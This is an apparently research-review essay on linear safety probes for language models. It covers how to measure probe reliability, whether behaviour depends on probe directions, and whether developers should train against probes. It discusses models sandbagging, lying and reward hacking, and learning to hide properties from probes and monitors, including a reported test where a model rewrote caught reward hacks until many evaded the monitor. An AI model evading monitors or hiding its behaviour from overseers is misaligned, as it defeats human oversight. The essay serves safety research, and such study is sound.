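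Every linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation ignores 4,095 dimensions, so counting ignored dimensions can't distinguish an excellent probe from a useless one. Most of those dimensions may also be unrelated to the property being probed. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in Llama-2-7B on a property outside safety, the birth year of a named person. They split the activation space into 4,096 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For 3,976 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would account for about 11 of the other 120, so only a little over 100 had a detectable linear relationship with birth year.

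The same caution applies to any attempt to recover what a model discards, because the discarded part may contain no information. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026), for example, reads a network's activations along fixed random directions to look for information that the final layer discards.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues directly tested the information that image classifiers discard. They call a classifier excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should change the answer. They built a network that can run backwards, so that its class scores and the values it discards together determine the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the discarded values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures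 looked like the second image but got exactly the class scores of the first.

Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the discarded values alone, and it did even better than the original. They blame the usual training loss, which rewards the right answer but doesn't require the classifier to use all the evidence for it. Logistic regression probes use the same kind of loss, so they can have the same problem. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), reports that training a classifier to withstand small changes to its input can make it ignore more of the changes that matter.

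### How much lies along the probe's direction

The first few measures are easier to follow with a small fictional dataset of eight activations, each with three coordinates. The probe has w = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0, so its output depends only on the first coordinate.

| Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (−1, −2, −6) |
| (3, 2, −6) | (−3, −2, 6) |
| (1, 0, −6) | (−1, 0, 6) |
| (3, 0, 6) | (−3, 0, −6) |

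The probe separates the classes perfectly. The second coordinate also carries some information about harm. The third varies a lot, but it takes the values 6 and −6 equally often in both classes.

**Variance along w.** The share of the activations' total variance that lies along the probe's direction is

wᵀΣw / (‖w‖² tr Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Here the variances are 5, 2 and 36, so the share is 5/43, or about 12%. That sounds low for a perfect probe, but 84% of the variance is in the third coordinate, which is irrelevant to harm. The share also depends on the units. If the developer divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, it rises to 33%, although the probe's verdicts stay the same.

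A share close to zero can still be a useful warning. Emneby and colleagues fitted a probe for birth year by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error without any penalty on large weights. This gives each principal component a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A component that hardly varies still has a little covariance with the target by chance, and dividing by a tiny variance turns this into a large weight. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ, and the weight becomes

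covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. The denominator can no longer get close to zero.

Emneby and colleagues tested both probes by taking the activation for one person and replacing its component along the probe's direction with another person's. The variance along the unpenalised direction was only 0.021, and the swap didn't bring the predicted decade of birth any closer to the other person's. The best ridge direction had a variance of 3.83, and the swap roughly halved the squared error.

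Even 3.83 is a small variance for this model. The largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, which by itself adds about 6 to the average across 4,096 dimensions, so the direction that worked had less variance than the average direction. A tiny share of the variance therefore suggests that the probe may have fitted noise, but a merely small share is little evidence of this. These probes were also regressions that predicted a number, whereas most safety probes are classifiers and already include a penalty.

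**Class difference along w.** Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the class averages. The share of the squared distance between them that lies along w is

(w·δ)² / (‖w‖² ‖δ‖²)

In the example, δ = (4, 2, 0), so the share is 16/20 = 80%. The other 20% lies along the second coordinate, which the probe ignores. This share is more informative than the share of variance because it excludes the third coordinate, where δ is zero.

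A difference-of-means probe always scores 100% on this measure, even when its training data is poor, because w and δ are the same vector. A lower score isn't necessarily a fault, because logistic regression can become more accurate by turning away from δ. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treats this turn away from δ as a weakness for finding how a model represents truth. Its difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's outputs. Later tests on refusal and sycophancy gave less consistent results.

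### What remains after removing the direction

A more direct test projects w out of every activation and fits a fresh probe to the rest. Its result is easier to compare across probes as a share of the original signal above guessing:

(AUROC after − 0.5) / (AUROC before − 0.5)

In the fictional dataset, projecting out w sets the first coordinate to zero. A new probe can still use the second coordinate, which is 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the harmful examples and −2, −2, 0 and 0 for the benign ones. Of the 16 harmful–benign pairs, the probe ranks 12 correctly and ties on 4. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875, so 75% of the signal remains.

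A high value means that a model could not hide the property from a newly trained linear probe just by erasing the component along w. *LEACE* proves that projecting out w makes linear prediction useless only if the entire difference between the class averages lies along w. If a probe's share on the previous measure is below 100%, some linearly readable information about the property therefore remains after the projection.

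Removing one direction usually leaves most of the signal. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the projection and 0.988 after the probe was refitted. In 58 of 60 runs, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a refitted probe by at most 0.02.

As the example of truth showed, a high value doesn't mean that the model has a second signal. This makes it hard to interpret the results of Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*. They asked language models to argue for right and wrong answers, then repeatedly removed the direction of a deception probe and fitted another. They found about 20 working directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones, and suspect they would find still more in more capable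 models. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, and Jiang found much more redundancy with 768 dimensions than with 128. The higher count may therefore come from longer vectors rather than more varied deception.

### The gap between a frozen and a fresh probe

The measures so far describe a probe on one model. To find out what training has changed, developers can compare the frozen probe with a fresh one on the same labelled texts.

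Suppose that training swaps the first two coordinates of all eight activations, so that (1, 2, 6) becomes (2, 1, 6). The frozen probe still reads the first coordinate, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.875. A fresh difference-of-means probe has w′ = (2, 4, 0) and an AUROC of 1. The gap and the angle are

AUROC(fresh) − AUROC(frozen) = 0.125

θ = arccos(w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)) = arccos(2/√20) ≈ 63°

The gap measures how much linearly readable information the frozen probe now misses. The angle is harder to interpret because it partly reflects how each probe was fitted. A difference-of-means probe on the original model would have had w = (4, 2, 0), already 27° from the frozen probe, and the difference-of-means direction rotated by only 37°. Developers should therefore fit both probes in the same way and allow for the sampling noise described earlier.

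The angle also treats every direction as equally important, even those along which the activations hardly vary. The correlation between the two probes' scores avoids this problem:

wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′)

On the trained activations in the example, it is 0.77, while the cosine of the angle is 0.45, so the two probes agree more than the angle suggests.

Neither the gap nor the angle shows when all the activations shift together, so developers also need to track recall at the old threshold or the drift in the scores.

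A large gap can exaggerate how much the model has changed, because part of the gap may come from a simple transformation of the activations, such as a rotation. Leask and Al Moubayed allow for this by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. If training only rotates the activations, the same weighted sum of the new activations gives the correctly rotated probe. A small gap can also mislead if both probes learned the same blind spots from the same examples.

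### Does the behaviour depend on the direction?

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads. To test this, researchers remove the direction while the model is running and measure

B(direction removed) − B(unchanged model)

where B is the share of responses that show the behaviour. They then repeat the test with random directions, because any damage to the activations can change behaviour.

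The write-up *A necessity check for linear safety probes* argues that before developers rely on a probe, they should project out its direction to test whether the behaviour it detects depends on that direction. Researchers often check only that a direction detects a behaviour and that adding or subtracting it steers the behaviour. But a direction that is merely correlated with the behaviour can pass the steering test if the push is strong enough.

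The author tested refusal and sycophancy in four model families, with directions from difference of means and from logistic regression. All of them could steer the model, but removing them had very different effects:

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means removed | Logistic regression removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusal rises by 3 points | Refusal falls |
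| Llama-3, sycophancy | Sycophancy falls | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails to reduce refusal | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

Neither method was reliably better. The write-up reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its table lists 0.49 for difference of means on Mistral, so that direction apparently didn't detect refusal either.

The author attributes the failures of difference of means to confounds. If the examples that show a behaviour are also longer or more formal than the others, the difference between the class averages mixes the behaviour with length or formality. When the confound accounts for the larger part of that difference, projecting out the direction mostly removes the confound, and the behaviour continues.

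To test for this, the author removed the direction along which the examples varied most within each class, then recomputed the difference of means. The cosine similarity between the recomputed and original directions was 0.12 for Mistral and 0.54 for Gemma-2, but at least 0.92 for Llama-3. In Gemma-2, removing the recomputed direction lowered refusal by 17 points, whereas removing the original had raised it by 3. This is good evidence that a confound was the problem in Gemma-2.

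The author turned this into a procedure that uses the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the recomputed one otherwise. If removing the chosen direction has no clear effect on behaviour, the procedure raises an alarm. It gave the right result in all 22 cases, finding a direction that worked in 17 and raising an alarm in the other 5. However, the author chose the 0.80 cutoff using the same data, so how well it works on other models and behaviours is unknown. The author has also seen a direction's ability to detect a behaviour and its causal effect on that behaviour diverge during fine-tuning.

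Confounding doesn't explain why logistic regression fails on sycophancy in Llama-3, but incomplete removal might. In the fictional dataset, projecting out w leaves 20% of the squared distance between the class averages, and later layers could use what remains.

For this reason, Jiang argues that removing one direction can't show whether a model needs the information. On two of Jiang's three tasks, a model lost at most 4.9% of its accuracy above chance after Jiang removed the probe's direction. Jiang then kept removing directions until newly trained probes did no better than guessing, up to a limit of 100 directions. In nine of ten cases, the model lost 78–98% of its accuracy above chance, while removing equally many random directions lowered that accuracy by at most 4%, so the model had needed the information.

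Removing a direction can also hurt a model's performance without erasing the information the probe reads. On the third task, which involves counting brackets, removing a single direction reduced one model's accuracy by about a third, although a refitted probe could still read the count perfectly. Jiang therefore recommends refitting the probe after every removal, before interpreting the change in behaviour. But removing more directions can cause other damage. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* finds that common removal methods may leave part of a concept in place and, in the worst case, destroy all the information the model needs for its task.

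Researchers can also break the probe's direction into smaller parts. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

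Removing features from both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller on data that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings (12.2% against 8.5%). The probe's direction therefore mixed features that affected the answer with features that mostly didn't.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B between the features that affect a probe and those that affect the model's output. Removing features that contributed only to the probe changed the probe's score but none of the model's top predictions. Removing features that contributed only to the output changed all of the top predictions. The method picks features by tracing what contributes to each result, so some of this split results from how the features were chosen.

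A direction that fails the necessity test can still be a good monitor if it reliably accompanies the behaviour. But training against a probe that reads this direction is riskier, because the model could lower the probe's score without changing its behaviour.

### What if the text gives the behaviour away?

To measure how much a probe relies on telltale words, researchers can remove the text that reveals the behaviour and compute

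AUROC(full text) − AUROC(filtered text)

The ICML 2026 workshop paper *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after removing text that revealed the behavior, including system prompts and the model's written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Filtering out such text is standard practice in evaluations of monitors that read only a model's output, but many probe evaluations leave it in.

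The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.89. These comparisons are between different models, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than the missing text. The fall of 8 to 38 points is the cleaner estimate of how much the probes rely on revealing text.

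Other studies of harmfulness probes have similar findings. *False Sense of Security* (2025) finds that these probes rely on surface patterns and trigger words, and do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is much worse than guessing, so the filtered text must still have contained information that separated the classes, but the probes ranked them in reverse. This suggests that the original result depended on particular words, but it doesn't show that the activations contain nothing else about intent.

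Jacobsen and colleagues showed that an easy cue can cause this kind of failure. They added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. Standard networks made at most a few errors on the training images. When the researchers removed the pixel, the error rates rose to 57% and 74%, although the digits were still clearly visible. Adding a loss that discouraged the network from discarding information about the digit reduced the 57% error rate to 35%.

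Filtering can mislead in two ways. If a system prompt tells the model to underperform, deleting the prompt may also remove the sandbagging, leaving the probe nothing to detect. If the model still reads the prompt and only the probe skips those tokens, later activations can still contain its information. Researchers should check that the behaviour persists after filtering, and compare the result with removing unrelated text of the same length. *The Illusion of Intent* offers a different test, using pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share the same vocabulary.

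### What developers can log during training

| Measure | What it needs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance along w | Activations on fixed texts | Every step |
| Share of the class difference along w | The same texts, labelled once | Every step |
| Signal left after projecting out w | Labelled texts and a new probe | At regular intervals |
| Gap and angle between frozen and fresh probes | Labelled texts and a new probe | At regular intervals |
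| Behaviour after removing w | New responses with independent labels | At checkpoints |
| AUROC lost by filtering text | Filtered texts with independent labels | At checkpoints |

The first four are suitable for routine logging because a developer can label a set of texts before training and reuse it. The share of variance is especially easy to compute, since wᵀΣw is the variance of the probe's scores. Logging scores along a few fixed random directions would also help show whether an unusual change is specific to the probe or affects the activations in general.

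However, a fixed set of texts can't reveal new kinds of bad behaviour that the model develops during training. Labels for a truth probe can also become outdated if training changes what the model believes, as may have happened with the fictional companies.

The last two measures require labels for what the model did. The probe can't supply these labels, because its mistakes would then count as correct. In some environments, software can record the behaviour, for example by logging whether the model opened a forbidden file. For deception, developers may need experts or a judge with access to the facts the model was hiding, since a judge that reads only the response could miss the same lies as the probe.

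### Is there a standard measure?

No standard measure exists, and researchers haven't agreed on what values would be acceptable. Those who go beyond AUROC choose their own tests and thresholds.

The most detailed proposal so far is the eleven-test audit in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Eight tests cover prediction, including whether the probe relies on shortcuts or on response length. Two cover causal claims, and one measures how robust the scores are to tampering with the activations. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves.

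An audit of four model families shows why a single score isn't enough. When a model refused a request for a violent scene, a probe for harmful requests gave 0.998 and a probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069. Both scores were correct, but a developer would need the second to predict the model's behaviour. In a test where the model took on different personas, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so a high score on that test could be weak evidence about safety.

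The causal tests gave the least settled results. Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how strongly each prompt's result depended on the probe's direction, and required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods. None of the four model families met this requirement. Two of the methods often agreed, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.80, but the third barely correlated with either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.6 threshold still needs calibration. Until researchers know which method to trust, their conclusion about whether a model uses a probe's direction may depend on the method they choose.

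## Should probes be used in training at all?

Opponents of training on probes want to keep them for checking the finished model. Supporters think developers could learn things from activations that they can't learn from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Whether to train on probes depends on how much bad behaviour the training removes, how much it only hides, and which other checks still work afterwards.

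### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz introduced the phrase "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025. His rule is that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the process that produced it or on the results of inspecting that process. Developers rely on inspection to detect misbehavior. If they train on the results, the model learns to pass inspection, and they can no longer see what it is thinking when they most need to.

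Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022. He expected training against a detector of bad thoughts to produce some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026) quotes both arguments in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them for today's language models.

Critics also point out that developers have no further check after activations. A developer who trains on outputs and suspects that the model has only learned to produce outputs that look good can read its written reasoning, then probe its activations. If the developer has already trained on the activations, a clean probe result could mean either that the model has improved or that the probe can no longer detect the problem.

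Supporters reply that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already reward answers that human raters like, although this can teach a model to flatter the raters. Experiments are needed to find out whether activations are a more dangerous target. Supporters also doubt that current probes are good enough to be worth protecting. The lie detector that flagged only 2–9% of Llama's spontaneous lies supports that doubt.

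They expect such training to cause fewer problems when a model has an easy honest way to earn its reward, because training will then favour fooling the probe only if that is even easier. This fits the Countdown experiments, where the honest method was easy to learn, and the coding experiments, where it wasn't. They are also less worried about probes for something like clumsy coding style, since losing such a probe would do little harm to safety.

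One prominent supporter worries more about refitting a probe throughout training than about freezing it, because refitting pushes the model to make the property unreadable to any probe. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably still read the property by fitting a new one. The experiments by Libon and colleagues have so far favoured refitting, but their runs were short. A toy network did learn to hide a feature from a constantly refitted probe, which is a reason to take the worry seriously in longer runs.

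Much of the argument is about research rather than immediate use. Critics fear that if a method seems to stop reward hacking, companies will adopt it unless someone has first proved that it hides the problem. Supporters answer that training systems at the largest companies are complicated and expensive to disrupt, so these companies won't add probes unless the benefit is large. Others think adding a detached probe to reinforcement learning would take only a few days of engineering.

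### How good does the probe have to be?

An intermediate view is that the danger depends on the probe. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that developers could study ways of removing misalignment by iterating or even training against a detector, and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that methods may differ greatly in how much they reduce misalignment relative to interpretability. A method may be worth using if it removes a hundred bad behaviours for each one it hides, but probably not if it hides as many as it removes.

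A probe is robust if hiding the property from it would damage the model's own reasoning. A linear probe isn't robust if it reads a direction that later layers don't need, because the probe's score can then change with almost no effect on the model's performance.

Byrnes describes a design that would make probes harder to evade. He thinks the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. If a probe reads the beliefs and its reward changes only the desires, no gradient would directly rewrite the beliefs to fool the probe. Byrnes later corrected his account to say that the reward will still reinforce a deceptive plan if the system happens to find one that the probe misses. Language models don't have this separation, since the same weights produce both the activations and the behaviour.

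A probe can also be a bad training signal even if the model never evades it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering experiments on features that represent transgressive actions, which were found by a sparse autoencoder rather than by fitting probes to labels. Strengthening such a feature made the model more likely to take a destructive action in some contexts but more cautious in others, apparently because it made the transgression more salient. Penalizing the feature in training could therefore remove the signal that makes a model stop.

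Another intermediate view is that developers can train on some measures of alignment if they reserve others for testing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends this approach. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures correlated with alignment, so there is no clean division between training signals and tests. The approach works only if the reserved measures fail in different ways from the ones used in training.

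### Could rewards do more damage than gradients?

Many researchers think it is safer to use a probe's score as a reward than to backpropagate through the probe, because the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations. Some critics expect the reward to be less safe, because it may teach the model a general way of thinking or writing that evades many probes, while backpropagating through one probe may teach it to evade only that one.

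The coding experiments partly support both sides. When models evaded the probe by changing their activations, the changes stayed fairly close to the penalised layer, but text that fooled one language-model judge also fooled others. So a reward can plausibly do broader damage through the text, even if it affects the activations less.

Supporters also compare probes to reward models, which are typically language models with a linear readout on the last layer. Years of training on reward model scores haven't obviously ruined interpretability. But a reward model usually runs as a separate network whose activations the model in training can't change, so this history is better evidence about probes on a frozen copy than about probes on the model itself.

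### What would change people's minds?

A proposed experiment would test the main empirical claims directly. Researchers would take models with known bad behaviours and several detectors for those behaviours, then train against only one detector. They would then measure how much of the behaviour remained and how well the other detectors caught it.

Critics of training on probes should worry less if long runs on tasks that reward deception made models more honest by an independent measure, and detectors not used in training still caught the remaining lies. The existing results on fresh probes don't meet this standard because the runs were short and the main tests used text that the trained models hadn't written.

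Supporters should change their minds if the unused detectors regularly fail together, especially in tasks where honesty is easy to learn. The evidence against using probes in training would be stronger still if newly trained linear and non-linear probes both failed while the model kept lying. Researchers would need independent evidence of when the model was lying to tell whether training had stopped the lying or only made it undetectable to the probes.

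No experiment can settle who should bear the burden of proof. Critics want evidence that a method is safe before anyone uses it on a powerful model, and some supporters fear that a taboo would prevent the research that could provide that evidence.

### Monitoring, choosing checkpoints and training

Running a probe on a deployed model puts no optimization pressure on the model as long as nobody uses the alerts to change it. Training on the probe's score puts direct pressure on the model, and using the score to choose which version of a model to keep applies less pressure than training but more than monitoring.

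*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the difference with a hypothetical example. Suppose 10 out of 100 training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model, after training between five and six models on average.

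If the developer instead adds the test to the training loss, and the test is easy to fool, the misaligned models learn to pass it and the chance stays at about 10%. The post concludes that developers should use such a test to reject models, not to train them.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that training never fixes anything. Suppose the developer retrains the 81 misaligned models that failed until they pass, and that this makes a fraction x of them aligned while the rest learn to hide. If every model that was already aligned stays aligned, the final number of aligned models is

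10 + 81x

This is 10 if x is zero, as in the post, but 71 if three quarters of the retrained models are really fixed. Retraining beats discarding once x exceeds about 0.49. But every model now passes the test, so the developer can't use it to tell which ones are aligned or to estimate x.

Rejection also has weaknesses. According to the post, if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. A commenter objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general.

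This matters even more for checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. Suppose that two checkpoints are either both aligned, with a probability of 10%, or both misaligned, and that the test's errors on them are independent. If one fails and the other passes, the probability of seeing this is

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if both are aligned

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if both are misaligned

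The two results cancel out, so the chance that the passing checkpoint is aligned is still 10%. A developer who reports only the pass would wrongly put it at 50%.

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest probe score causes a similar problem. Suppose that 30 checkpoints are equally deceptive and their scores are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest-scoring checkpoint will be about 0.2 below the average, although it is no more honest than the others. If the variation is just measurement noise, scoring that checkpoint on new text will show that its low score was due to chance. If some checkpoints lie in ways that the probe persistently misses, choosing the lowest score favours them, and measuring again with the same probe won't help.

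Selecting checkpoints with a probe is still weaker than gradient training because developers can only choose among existing checkpoints. However, they then continue training from the chosen checkpoint and use test results to choose data and settings for the next run. Over many rounds, this can become a slow form of training against the probe.

### What developers do

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain were sent to a language model, the error rate was lower than with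 either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens works badly on long prompts, so Kramár and colleagues designed non-linear probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. These didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence. Such attackers also optimize against the probe, but they can change only the text, not the model's weights.

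Goodfire openly promotes the use of model internals in training. Its *Intentional design* compares the expected advance to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering, and predicts that most of the early benefit will come after a model's initial training. Its *Large Language Models* page for prospective customers advertises a 58% reduction in hallucinations from using probes as rewards, at about one ninetieth of the cost of a language-model judge. The training itself accounted for only a small part of that reduction.

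The same page describes using probes to filter training data. Removing the examples that a probe linked to a harmful behaviour reduced that behaviour by 63%, and leaving out whole problematic data sources reduced it by 84%. Filtering did much less in Goodfire's sycophancy experiment, where the trait was hardly visible in individual examples.

Anthropic uses probes to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for cyber misuse. The probes distinguish three kinds of use: prohibited uses, which are almost never legitimate, such as developing computer worms; risky work that defenders also do, such as writing exploits; and common tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities. Because only vetted partners had access to the model, Anthropic did not block the requests that the probes flagged. For models on general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and many of the risky ones.

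It also monitored the model's activations during training. Staff periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature for a concept such as deception or reward hacking was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied files it couldn't delete, and it turned out that a bug had left out the deletion tool.

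The card reports that Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way but "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". Restoring a missing tool removes the reason for the workaround, while penalising the guilt feature could teach the model to use the same workaround without activating the feature. But even a good repair means that the monitor has influenced training. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that the company continued this monitoring, including for signs that a model privately recognises that it is being graded.

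### Keeping some probes out of training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a policy modelled on the usual split between training, validation and test data in machine learning. Anthropic's audits and its monitoring of training and deployment are treated as the test set, so staff don't train or iterate against them. When one of these checks finds a problem, staff build a simple separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both the checks and the evaluation.

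Anthropic followed a version of this after early users of Mythos Preview reported destructive actions. It added training tasks that penalised such behaviour but did not copy the situations where users had seen it. These tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so the model gained nothing by finding a more covert way to do the same. The company did not try to fix some other problems because it hadn't studied their causes well enough to do so in a principled way.

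A policy against training on a signal doesn't guarantee that the signal stays out of training. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT), but it lists two exceptions for reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of the training data, and a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the same error had affected two earlier models and that similar incidents had happened before. Although these cases didn't involve probes, a probe score could leak into a reward in the same way.

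Held-out probes also become less useful each time developers check them and retrain. Suppose each round of training introduces ten bad behaviours, and a held-out probe misses one. If developers remove the nine it finds, then after 20 rounds the model has 20 bad behaviours and the probe detects none. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection, because the behaviours that survive are the ones that go undetected. It recommends testing and releasing the version of the model from before any training on interpretability alongside the new one. Developers can then compare the two, but the older version's test results don't show that the newer one is safe.

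Anthropic has tested how much repeated feedback helps a model evade a monitor. It gave Mythos Preview transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, all of them were still detected often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. This monitor gives reasons in words, unlike a linear probe, and developers don't ordinarily try to fool their own monitors. Even so, the difference shows why a developer should limit how often the results of a held-out check feed back into training.

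A fresh probe can share the old one's blind spots, so in addition to a set of probe weights, a developer should reserve labelled data from different situations and preferably a check that doesn't use activations at all. Once results from this data have guided a fix, the developer should treat the data as part of development and collect new data for the final test.

If the final test finds deception, the safest response under the rejection argument is to discard the model or return to a much earlier version, not to patch it until it passes. That could waste months of work on a large model, so developers should decide before they see the scores which results would stop a release.
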